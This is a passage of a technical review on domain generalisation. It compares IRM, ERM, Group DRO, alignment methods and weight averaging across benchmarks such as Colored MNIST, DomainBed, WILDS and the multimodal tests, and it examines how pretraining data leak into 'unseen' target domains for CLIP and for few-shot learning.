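In the table, IRM scored 51.7% even with three widely differing sources, although two should be enough for it to reject colour on this task. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou showed in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) that optimisation caused some of the trouble in this period. They trained networks with two hidden layers on Colored MNIST using nine methods, including IRMv1 and V-REx.

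All nine methods failed at each of five penalty weights when trained from random initialisation. IRM reached 54.0% accuracy on the target domain. Most researchers recommended training with plain ERM first and then switching on the penalty, which raised IRM to 68.9%. But the right length for the first phase differed between methods, and an overlong one could cut target accuracy by more than 20%. Zhang and colleagues chose the best of five lengths using results on the target domain.

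They then tried the opposite test, starting with a network trained on digits without colour, which scored 72.1%. They continued training it on the coloured digits with the largest penalty in their range. Under all six methods tested, target accuracy fell as the network began to use colour. Penalties that were too strong for the optimiser to handle from a random start were still too weak to keep a network at the correct solution.

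Their remedy was to build the features beforehand. They trained a first network as usual and split the training images into those it classified correctly and those it did not. They then trained a second network to do well on both groups, which forced it to find features the first had not learned. Finally, they trained a single network to reproduce the outputs of both, froze its features, and used each method only to fit a classifier on top. The six methods scored between 68.4% and 70.4%, whereas ERM scored 35.6% on the same features. So the penalty did help to reject colour once the network had learned both features and could no longer change them.

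### Several kinds of shortcut in text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) compared ERM and IRMv1 by training a linear classifier on the 768 output features of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, with the model's own weights frozen. The comparison is clean because both methods adjust the same few classifier weights and differ only in their objective.

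There were three tasks: deciding whether readers would find a book review helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. Grunenwald and colleagues created a shortcut for each task in three ways:

- **The label produces the shortcut.** They inserted a word tied to the class, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of" throughout the text. It matched the label in 70% of texts in one source, 90% in the other and none in the target. They also made 20% of the training labels wrong.
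- **A hidden cause affects both.** A hidden variable changed some of the labels and also determined the inserted word. The word followed that variable with 1% errors in one source and 10% in the other, and always contradicted it in the target.
- **Selection creates the shortcut.** They inserted nothing, but chose texts so that an existing property, such as star rating or length, went with the expected class in 70% of one source and 90% of the other. The target contained only the exceptions.

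Accuracy in the target was as follows, with ERM first and IRM second:

| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| Hidden cause | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRM scored higher than ERM on the target domain in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on new texts from the source domains. Its advantage on the target tended to grow as the strength of the shortcut differed more between the two sources. When the shortcut was equally strong in both, there was no difference for IRM to detect, and it behaved like ERM.

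The choice of λ again relied on the target. Grunenwald and colleagues set it to 100 because that value gave the best or nearly the best target accuracy in 31 of 48 combinations of task, shortcut and noise. Target accuracy was usually similar for the other values they tried, from 50 to 125, so the exact value mattered less than in Colored MNIST. But an engineer who compared IRM with ERM on source data would have chosen ERM every time.

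The results for hidden causes are less certain than the table suggests. In the search for λ, ERM beat every version of IRM in all 12 combinations of task and label noise with this kind of shortcut, leading the best one by 0.9 to 3.3 points. These figures contradict the paper's text, which states that IRM consistently outperformed ERM in that search.

IRM also had limited success with shortcuts that carry meaning of their own. Grunenwald and colleagues used the link between gender and profession in about 397,000 biographies as a shortcut. They resampled the data so that 99% of people in one source, 80% in the other and none in the target had the typical gender for their profession. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average target accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, the pair with the most similar biographies, it raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is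 still worse than guessing.

In another experiment, film reviews mentioned Morgan Freeman if they were positive and Adam Sandler if they were negative, always in one source and 85% of the time in the other. With λ at 10, IRM's overall accuracy on the test reviews was 74.5%, compared with 73.9% for ERM. With λ at 100, it fell to 70.4%. The heavier penalty made the model less sensitive to misleading names on average, but inserting the "negative" actor into positive reviews made it about 5 points more accurate on them, so it was still using the name, in the opposite direction.

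Grunenwald and colleagues also name two cases in which IRM may find no stable relation. In the first, the hidden cause affects the label more strongly in one domain than in another. In the second, the label shapes the text, as a film's genre does, and class frequencies change between domains. They avoided the second case by keeping the classes balanced in every domain, which hospitals with different rates of pneumonia can't do.

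### From planted shortcuts to natural data

Success on a planted shortcut shows that a method can reject that shortcut under the conditions the experiment's designers chose, and those conditions tend to favour invariance. In Colored MNIST the stable feature predicts less well than colour during training, so a method can do well just by avoiding whatever predicts best. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that looks for the second-easiest feature to learn. It scored 70.9% on Colored MNIST but 51.0% on a version with different noise levels, where the digit predicts better than colour. ERM scored 71.7% on that version, and IRM, using the prepared features, still did better at 80.3%.

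How badly ERM does in such a test also depends partly on how much the researchers weaken the real signal by adding label noise. In the news task with inserted words, during the search for λ, ERM scored 80.7% in the target domain when the training labels were clean and 30.9% when a quarter of them were wrong. IRM with λ at 100 scored 73.3% and 80.5% respectively. On book reviews, ERM was far behind IRM even with clean labels, at 41.2% compared with 67.6%.

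Planted domains also differ in only one respect. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that aligning features separately within each class could solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, because the mix of digits and the label frequencies are the same in every domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven image collections in which the domain changes the relation between image and label. In the other six, the domain mainly changes the images, so a penalty designed to detect unstable relations may have little to detect.

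Zhang and colleagues also tested their prepared features on one natural dataset, the Camelyon-17 tissue images, training on three hospitals and testing on another. With settings chosen on source data, ERM scored 66.6% from the usual initialisation and 78.2% on the prepared features. IRM scored 78.0% on the same features, so the penalty that had added 34 points on coloured digits gave no improvement here. Nobody planted the differences between these hospitals, and we can't tell from the scores whether IRM failed to remove a reversed shortcut or there was none to remove.

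## Benchmark comparisons of training methods

Most image collections contain no planted shortcut, so researchers judge a training method on them by comparing its scores with those of other methods. Before 2020 such comparisons were hard to trust because papers used different networks, data and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed that runs every method under the same conditions, and much later work follows its procedure.

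### DomainBed

The 2020 release contained seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are artificial, and each domain in Rotated MNIST holds digits rotated by a different angle. The other five are PACS, Office-Home, VLCS (four older photo collections that share five object classes), Terra Incognita (camera-trap photos of wild animals at four locations) and DomainNet (six styles of image, including infographics and quick doodles).

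Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight specialised methods. Four align features: CORAL, MMD, and domain-adversarial training with and without separate alignment for each class. The others are IRM, Group DRO, Mixup and MLDG. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG tests each update on source domains temporarily set aside. For every method and target domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so their error margins include chance variation from the search. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

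With settings chosen on source data, ERM averaged 67.0% across the seven collections, and the eight specialised methods averaged between 65.5% (Group DRO) and 67.2% (CORAL). IRM averaged 66.0%, and most of its gap to ERM came from DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% to ERM's 41.2%. On the other six collections, the two methods differed by an average of 0.2 points.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ERM with the best published results on four collections, and ERM scored 0.8 to 2.0 points higher on each. They attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that the same changes might improve rival methods.

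### Three rules for choosing a model

DomainBed offers three rules for choosing a method's settings:

- **Validation on the sources.** The engineer sets aside some X-rays from A, B and C, pools them, and keeps the model that is most accurate on them. This assumes that D resembles the sources.
- **Validation on a held-out source.** For each combination of settings, the engineer trains three models, each without one of the hospitals, and averages their accuracy at the missing hospital. The best settings then go into a final model trained on all three. This assumes that hospitals are draws from one population.
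- **Validation on the target.** The engineer uses labelled X-rays from D. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept this as a valid test. They report it for reference, and limit it to 20 looks at the target per method, with no early stopping.

The table gives average accuracy under each rule, with and without Colored MNIST. The averages without it follow from the published scores.

| Rule | Collections | ERM | CORAL | MMD | IRM | Group DRO |
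|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | All seven | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| Held-out source | All seven | 63.8 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Target | All seven | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 69.2 | 68.4 |
| Sources | Without Colored MNIST | 69.5 | 69.8 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| Held-out source | Without Colored MNIST | 68.7 | 69.6 | 68.4 | 67.3 | 66.8 |
| Target | Without Colored MNIST | 70.7 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 69.0 | 69.6 |

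Across all seven collections, IRM ranks eighth of nine under source validation and second under target validation, but the whole improvement comes from Colored MNIST. Without that collection, IRM ranks last under target validation and trails ERM by more than a point under every validation rule. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that IRM works and only needs better tuning.

MMD's lead under the held-out rule also comes from Colored MNIST. This dataset has only two source domains, so the rule compares settings using models trained on just one. ERM's score there fell from 52.0% to 34.2%, while MMD's fell less, to 42.6%. On the remaining collections, ERM was slightly ahead of MMD.

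The rule for choosing a method's settings can matter more than the method itself. On Terra Incognita, ERM's accuracy rose from 47.2% with source validation to 52.7% with target validation, while the best specialised method led ERM by only 2.1 points when both used source validation. A researcher who tunes a new method on the target and compares it with a published ERM score from source validation could therefore report a gain of more than five points even if the method is no better than ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

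### Group DRO and natural shifts

Group DRO replaces the average source loss with the worst one:

minimise over h: maxₑ Rₑ(h)

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) keeps a weight for each domain during training. On each batch, it multiplies each weight by exp(step size × domain loss), rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the network on the weighted loss. Suppose three hospitals start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. With a step size of 1, which is much larger than those used in practice, the third hospital's weight rises from 33% to 48% and the other two fall to 26%.

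Loss on a mixture of domains can't exceed the loss on its worst component, so a model with a low worst-case loss also has a low loss at any hospital whose data are a mixture of A, B and C. This guarantee doesn't cover a hospital with a scanner that none of them uses. The method also stops working when a large network fits all its training data, because every domain's loss is then close to zero. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, who adapted it to neural networks in 2019, found that it needed strong regularisation for this reason.

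WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, tests methods on distribution shifts that arise in practice. Its ten datasets include satellite images from later years, photographs from new camera traps and tissue slides from new hospitals. IRM, CORAL and Group DRO did not consistently improve on ERM. On the tissue slides (Camelyon17), average accuracy at the target hospital was 70.3% for ERM, 68.4% for Group DRO, 64.2% for IRM and 59.5% for CORAL. Repeated runs of the same method had standard deviations of six to eight points, so a single run of each could easily have ranked the four differently.

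Group DRO did help on one WILDS task, detecting toxic online comments that mention various demographic groups, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 56% to 70%. All of those groups appear in the training data, so the method could give more weight to the groups the model did worst on. It can't do this for a domain with no training data, such as a new hospital.

In 2023, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt built TableShift, a similar benchmark for tables of records, with 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in areas such as health and finance. Some robust training methods had a smaller shift gap than ordinary ones, but this was because they were less accurate in the source domains. No method consistently did better than standard tree-based models such as XGBoost.

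### Weight averaging

Weight averaging, which has no invariance penalty, produced some of the clearest gains over ERM on DomainBed. As a network trains, its weights keep moving within a region of low loss. Weight averaging takes the mean of the weights at many training steps and uses the resulting single network for prediction.

The usual explanation for why weight averaging helps on unseen domains involves flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. For example, a network with a single weight might have low loss between −1 and 1 on the source domains and between −1.5 and 0.5 on the target domain. Training might stop at 0.9, where the loss is low on the sources but high on the target. The weight's average over many training steps is more likely to be near 0, where both losses are low.

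SWAD (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages a network's weights from every training step, starting when validation loss stops improving and ending when it starts to rise. On DomainBed's five non-MNIST collections, it averaged 66.9% accuracy, 2.7 points above the 64.2% for ERM in the same researchers' runs. Adding CORAL's alignment to SWAD raised the average by another 0.4 points, to 67.3%. Later that year, Arpit, Wang and colleagues reached 68.0% by training several networks separately, averaging each one's weights over training, and combining their predictions.

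Flatness may not fully explain why averaging helps. *Exploring Mode Connectivity in Krylov Subspace for Domain Generalization*, a paper for ICLR 2026, cites theoretical work showing that flat minima do not always generalise better. Its method instead searches for a better model along low-loss paths between solutions. Whatever the reason, averaging adds almost no computation at prediction time, and any method said to benefit from invariance should have to outperform it.

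### Published gains and repeated runs

Researchers still use DomainBed's procedure in 2026, usually with newer networks. For example, *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) fine-tunes a CLIP model on the same five collections, chooses settings on source data and averages three runs. Its scores are hard to compare with those from 2020 because CLIP was pretrained on web-scale data.

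Results can differ between research groups by much more than the margin of error from one group's three runs. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists published scores beside those from its own repeat runs. On Terra Incognita, the published scores were 56.4% for ERM with an information bottleneck and 46.1% for plain ERM, a gap of about ten points. In the repeat runs, the two methods scored 50.3% ± 0.7 and 49.0% ± 0.8, a gap of 1.3 points. Much of the published gap could come from a difference in how the original researchers chose their settings, since validating on the target domain raised ERM's score on this collection by 5.5 points in 2020.

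The ranking of methods also changes between papers. In the 2020 study, MMD beat ERM on Terra Incognita by 2.1 points. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, from June 2026, lists the same 47.2% for ERM but 42.2% for MMD, five points lower.

PACS scores vary too, though the order of the methods is steadier:

| Source of the PACS scores | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
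|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 85.7 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* | 85.5 | 83.5 | 86.2 |
| *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* | 83.8 | 81.1 | 83.5 |

The middle row comes from *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), which collected its figures from earlier papers. ERM and CORAL are within a point of each other in every row, and IRM is 1.3 to 2.7 points below ERM. The June tables also include Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across domains. Fishr scores 85.5% on PACS, 1.7 points above ERM, but its lead on DomainNet is 0.1 points.

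A method's advantage can also depend on how much of the network it trains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (October 2026) describes a causal method that gained 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on Office-Home with the pretrained network frozen. Freezing lets researchers compare objectives on the same features, but it also keeps accuracy low. ERM averaged 62.2% on PACS, more than 20 points below its usual score. With the whole network trained and photographs as the target, the causal method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are the easiest PACS style and leave little room for improvement, so this result doesn't rule out an advantage on sketches.

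### Geometric rate–distortion invariance

*Geometric Rate–Distortion Invariance for Domain Generalization* (ICML 2026) introduces RDI, an alignment method that treats each class in each domain as a low-dimensional plane in the network's feature space. The plane contains the directions in which examples of the class vary. RDI turns the planes for the same class in different domains towards one another. A second term controls their volume, so that they don't collapse and lose what distinguishes one class from another. RDI aligns each class separately, which should avoid the conflict that arises when hospitals have different rates of disease.

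According to the paper's abstract, RDI is "competitive with strong DG baselines" on DomainBed. In *新算法实现AI精准跨域判别*, the Chinese science journalist 甘 (2026) makes the stronger claim that RDI's average accuracy significantly exceeds that of mainstream invariance methods, with both convolutional networks and transformers. Neither gives a figure for the gain over ERM. Beating other invariance methods is also less impressive than it sounds, because many of them score no better than ERM.

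### The multimodal study of 2026

In May 2026, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* repeated the DomainBed comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. The researchers trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, chose among these by validation on the source domains, and then averaged three runs.

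The table shows the accuracy of models trained on every domain except the target. JAT is the method closest to the domain-adversarial training in DomainBed. The last column shows the accuracy of a model trained on the target itself.

| Task and inputs | ERM | Best specialised method | JAT | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens (video, sound) | 59.8 | 64.9 (MBCD) | 63.0 | 71.1 |
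| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (video, sound) | 68.9 | 71.0 (MOOSA) | 69.8 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults at different speeds (vibration, sound) | 69.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 70.9 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment across languages (video, sound, text) | 65.6 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 66.1 | 75.2 |

The paper describes the gains over ERM as marginal, which is fair for two of the tasks but not for motor faults, where the best method led by 8.3 points, or the kitchens, where the lead was 5.1 points. The stronger objection to the specialised methods is that their gains on one task don't carry over to others. MBCD was best in the kitchens but worst on motor faults, where it scored 69.1%, slightly below ERM. Its lead in the kitchens also shrank to 0.7 points when the researchers switched to transformer networks.

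For the task with humans, animals and cartoons, the study reports a standard deviation between runs of 1.6 points for ERM and 1.3 for MOOSA, so the standard error of the difference between their three-run averages is about 1.2 points. MOOSA's lead of 2.0 points is less than twice that, and MOOSA was the best of eight methods. If all eight were no better than ERM and varied by 1.5 points between runs, the best would still come out about 1.2 points ahead on average. However, MOOSA and another method, SimMMDG, took the top two places in each of the three runs, which would be unlikely if all the methods were equal. MOOSA probably has a real but small advantage.

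The large gains also provide little evidence about invariance between domains, because MOOSA adds training tasks such as reconstructing one kind of input from another and balances the influence of the different inputs. JAT, which does push features to be similar across domains, beat ERM on all four tasks, by 3.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.5 points. The study did not include IRM, CORAL or Group DRO.

Changing the pretrained model made a much bigger difference. A large CLIP model with no training on the source domains scored 91.1% on humans, animals and cartoons, 20 points more than MOOSA, although CLIP's web training data probably covered all three. The same model scored only 33.0% in the kitchens.

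### What a null result implies about invariance

A null result on these benchmarks means that any average benefit is small, but it could still exist. DomainBed's experiments used three repetitions and had standard errors of around half a point on PACS, so they could easily fail to detect a half-point improvement. They would probably have detected a three-point improvement, but nobody found one that large for IRM or alignment on the natural collections. An engineer with data from three hospitals and none from D therefore has good reason to start with well-tuned ERM and weight averaging.

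The result is weaker evidence against the causal theory, because the theory predicts much of it. Six of DomainBed's seven collections have mainly covariate shift, where IRM has no advantage, and they probably supply too few source domains for its guarantees to hold. Accuracy scores alone don't show whether these collections contain shortcuts that do harm in the target domain.

DomainBed's training settings may put invariance methods at a disadvantage too. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that the original IRM experiment on Colored MNIST used batches of 25,000 images, while DomainBed uses fewer than 512, with a default of 64. IRM's penalty depends on a gradient estimated from each batch, and the error in that estimate is about 20 times larger with 64 images than with 25,000. This is a stronger defence of IRM on Colored MNIST than on photographs,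 because few people could train a large network with batches of 25,000 photographs.

ERM in these comparisons also learns some invariance, through data augmentation. DomainBed crops images at random, changes their colours and turns a tenth of them grey, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe as a way of removing features. If colour is a shortcut, this augmentation already helps every method ignore it. The benchmark therefore measures what a learned invariance adds to those its designers chose by hand.

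On the tissue slides in WILDS, IRM and CORAL both had lower average accuracy than ERM. This result is harder to dismiss because the slides come from real hospitals with different staining and scanning. But accuracy varied so much between runs that even this result is stronger evidence of no clear gain than of harm.

Small positive results need the same caution. In *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2021) reported an average lead of 0.9% over 13 other methods on DomainBed's seven collections, and attributed it to better invariance. SWAD achieved a larger gain without enforcing invariance, so a lead of that size could equally come from smoother training. An experiment with a shortcut deliberately added to the data could help distinguish between these explanations.

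## Pretraining with the target domain removed

When a network's pretraining data covered the "unseen" domain, a training method can do well there by preserving what the network learned in pretraining, even if nothing the network learns from the source domains helps. This leakage matters to researchers who want to know whether a method generalises from its source domains. An engineer who only wants a good classifier for hospital D should still use the best weights available.

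### Changing the starting weights

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, looked for leakage by training the same ImageNet network in two ways. Linear probing trains only the last layer, so it depends almost entirely on the pretrained features. Fine-tuning updates every layer and makes more use of the source domains, and it normally does better when there is enough training data. These were the accuracies in the hidden domain:

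| Hidden domain | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, paintings | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, average of four | 67.9% | 65.5% |

Linear probing generally did better relative to fine-tuning when the hidden domain looked more like ImageNet. In Office-Home it beat fine-tuning on photographs, product images and art, and did slightly worse on clip art, the style least like ImageNet. This suggests that the pretrained features account for much of the accuracy in these domains. But fine-tuning can also damage good pretrained features, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so the result doesn't prove leakage.

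They then switched to self-supervised weights, from a network that learned to match altered copies of the same ImageNet image without using labels. With these weights, fine-tuning beat linear probing on Office-Home by 57.3% to 43.4%. Yu and colleagues compared ten training methods on five image collections, and the ranking changed. The table gives the average accuracy of six of the methods and, in brackets, their rank among the ten. ResNet-50 is the network that DomainBed uses, and ViT is a transformer.

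| Method | ResNet-50, labelled ImageNet | ResNet-50, self-supervised | ViT, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 (1) | 69.0 (1) | 73.8 (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9 (2) | 67.8 (3) | 71.9 (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3) | 65.4 (8) | 71.8 (6) |
| ERM | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 72.0 (2) |
| IRM | 67.5 (9) | 65.5 (7) | 71.6 (7) |

RSC, which during training hides the features the network relies on most, rose from seventh to second. Fishr fell from third to eighth or sixth. SWAD, the weight-averaging method, stayed first throughout. The ranks in the last column mean little, though, because only 0.4 points separate second place from seventh.

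IRM's gap to ERM shrank from 2.1 points to 0.2, but the starting weights may not be the reason. Most of the original gap came from DomainNet, where Yu and colleagues trained for three times as many steps as the standard protocol. They also took most of the older scores from earlier papers. IRM still did not outperform ERM, so there is no sign that labelled pretraining had masked a large benefit of IRM.

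Yu and colleagues propose two changes to the usual protocol:

- **Use self-supervised weights or none.** Training from scratch is the safest choice, but only two of the collections, DomainNet and NICO++, are large enough for it. On the ranking of methods, training from scratch had a correlation of 0.261 with labelled pretraining and of 0.576 and 0.600 with the two self-supervised versions. With only ten methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so this is suggestive at best.
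- **Test each trained model on several hidden domains.** It is harder to tune one model to three targets than to one. When Yu and colleagues deliberately chose settings on target data, the unfair gain was 35% to 79% smaller with three targets than with one.

The first change removes ImageNet's labels but keeps its images. Self-supervised pretraining still uses a million photographs, so photographs remain a poor choice of unseen domain.

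### Target images that the model already knew

CLIP is trained to convert images and captions into vectors, with similar vectors for an image and its own caption. It can therefore classify a picture without further training by choosing the closest of several phrases, such as "a photo of a dog". *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a CLIP model matched each target image to its correct class before it was trained on the source domains. This measure, the alignment score, is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector of the phrase naming its correct class.

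The score strongly predicted which target images the model would classify correctly after fine-tuning on the sources. Accuracy was near zero for some of the lowest scores and nearly perfect for high ones. Teterwak and colleagues also measured how closely each target image resembled its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data, but this similarity predicted accuracy much less well. Seeing a similar image in pretraining seems to matter less than having learned to connect such images with the right word.

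They then split the target images of five DomainBed collections into well-aligned and poorly aligned ones. They first discarded the images with the lowest scores, which were often mislabelled, and those with the highest, which often had the class name written in the picture. Average accuracies were as follows:

| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with no further training | 79.0% | 48.1% |
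| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on all domains, including the target | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood, the best single method on both halves, keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP. ERM lets the model drift further and was less accurate than CLIP without fine-tuning. CORAL, which aligns features across the source domains, was slightly worse than ERM on both halves.

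CLIPood's accuracy was 27.6 points lower on the poorly aligned images, but not all of that drop is due to weak pretraining. The model trained on the target domain also lost 15.2 points, so these images are harder for any model. In most of the collections, they tend to show the named object at a small size. The gap between CLIPood and the target-trained model is a fairer measure, and it grew from 6.3 points to 18.7. Much of that increase comes from the camera-trap photos in Terra Incognita. Without that collection, the published scores give a gap of 0.4 points on well-aligned images and 7.6 on poorly aligned ones.

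Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about why some images are better aligned than others. A sketch of a dog may have a low alignment score because CLIP saw few sketches, or because the dog is tiny. Separating these explanations requires removing sketches from the pretraining data and training the model again.

### CLIP trained without drawings

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, did this on a large scale. They divided web images into natural images and *renditions*, meaning sketches, paintings, clip art and similar pictures. They started with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million. They then sorted these in three steps:

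1. An annotator labelled 19,000 random images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The rule depended on texture. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and images with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions.
2. The researchers trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these images and used another 3,000 to select one classifier for natural images and one for renditions.
3. They made each classifier so strict that 98% of the images it selected from those 3,000 were correct, and ran both on the whole collection. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They left out the rest, almost two thirds of the collection.

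The labels were fairly reliable. When two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the images, the majority label matched the original for 93% of them. The researchers also cleaned the standard test sets, which contained images from outside their named domains. Of 1,000 images they checked from DomainNet's "real" domain, 111 were renditions.

They trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images and tested it on the cleaned test sets:

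| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as CLIP trained on a random sample of the same size, but slightly more accurate on natural images. On most rendition tests, its accuracy stayed at about 0.4 times that of the random-sample model for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. If this holds at larger scales, CLIP's high scores on drawings come more from the drawings in its training data than from what it learned from photographs. The 98.6% that a large CLIP model reached on PACS is therefore weak evidence of generalisation to new styles.

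Some ability did carry over, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes. However, the classifiers probably missed a few renditions, so the accuracy of a model that has never seen one may be lower.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers had reached a more favourable conclusion about CLIP after deleting only the pretraining images that closely resembled test images. CLIP still did well on renditions, but the new classifiers found at least 11 million renditions in the remaining data. Testing on data recorded after pretraining has a similar weakness, since new data can come from a domain already seen in pretraining. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) reports that forecasting models pretrained on Wikipedia traffic were slightly better at forecasting later Wikipedia traffic, though the association was weak and may have other causes.

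### Mixing natural images and renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the ratio of renditions to natural images while keeping the total fixed. At every size they tried, a mixture gave the best overall accuracy on the two styles. The main text gives the best ratio as 1:3 to 1:1, but the caption of the corresponding chart gives it as 1:1 to 3:1, so only a 1:1 ratio falls within both ranges.

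Another experiment kept the natural images fixed and added increasing numbers of renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. CLIP therefore learned something useful about drawings from photographs, but much more from a small number of drawings. The table above shows the same thing, since the model trained on the random sample came within 2.5 points of one trained on 28% renditions, even though renditions made up only an estimated 8% to 14% of the sample. The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, such as photographs with drawn elements, which may have helped.

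These mixtures show how to do well on two domains when both are in the training data. Because the experiment treats all drawings and paintings as one domain, it doesn't test how a model trained on several styles would perform on a style left out of training. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tests this with controlled training sets and finds that CLIP needs diverse training domains to generalise to unseen ones.

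### The cost of excluding the target in few-shot learning

Few-shot learning is classification with very few labelled examples, such as telling five written characters apart after seeing one example of each. In the standard tests, the model is first pretrained on other classes from the same dataset, so it has already seen many other characters in the same style of handwriting. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) measured how much this pretraining helps.

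The experiments used eight image collections, covering music notation, historical and handwritten characters, medical scans and natural photographs. For each target collection, they compared three starting points: no pretraining, pretraining on other classes from the same collection, and pretraining on one of the other seven collections. They covered three kinds of few-shot model, with 5 or 20 classes and 1, 5 or 10 examples per class.

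Same-domain pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 points over no pretraining, and out-of-domain pretraining raised it by 23.75. Excluding the target domain therefore reduced the gain by 9.66 points, or 29%. For the two collections of natural photographs, the reduction was only 2 to 3 points, but that was still 20% to 22% of the gain because pretraining of any kind helped less there.

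These averages combine sources that performed very differently. After the models had adapted to the few labelled target examples, the best source for a target beat the worst by 11.2 points on average and by 20.7 in the most sensitive setting. An outside source can be better than the target's own domain. In one test with 20 handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection and five examples of each, pretraining on other Omniglot characters gave 61.7% accuracy, while the seven outside sources gave between 45.5% and 72.6%. The collections range from about 4,000 to 323,000 images, so some sources may have done better because they were larger or more varied rather than closer to the target.

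Adapting the model to the few labelled target examples added 7.69 points on average after out-of-domain pretraining and 1.37 after same-domain pretraining, which closed roughly two thirds of the gap between the two. This isn't possible in domain generalisation, because hospital D supplies no labelled X-rays.

Labels in the source data made little difference. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also pretrained models by treating each unlabelled image as its own class, using altered copies of the image as that class's examples. After adaptation, this gained 27.71 points, compared with 27.97 for pretraining with labels. If images alone are this useful, the self-supervised weights that Yu and colleagues recommend may still help a model considerably on domains that resemble ImageNet.

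The study pretrains on one source at a time and then supplies a few labelled target examples. It measures how much leaving the target domain out of pretraining reduces performance, but does not test whether several sources are better than one.

### Choosing a source before training

With an average of 11.2 points between the best and worst source, it would be useful to identify a good one without pretraining on them all. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues propose a score for this, built as follows:

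1. For each pair of source and target, compute a set of similarity measures that don't require pretraining on the source. Some compare simple properties, such as brightness, number of classes and type of content. Others measure how far the two sets of images overlap in a network's feature space, how well a model trained on the target examples separates the source's classes, or how accurately a network trained to reconstruct target images can reconstruct source images.
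2. Use factor analysis, a statistical method that summarises many correlated measures in a few underlying factors, to reduce them to seven.
3. Pretrain on the available sources, measure the actual gains, and keep the factor that correlates with them most closely. The best one had a correlation of 0.748.
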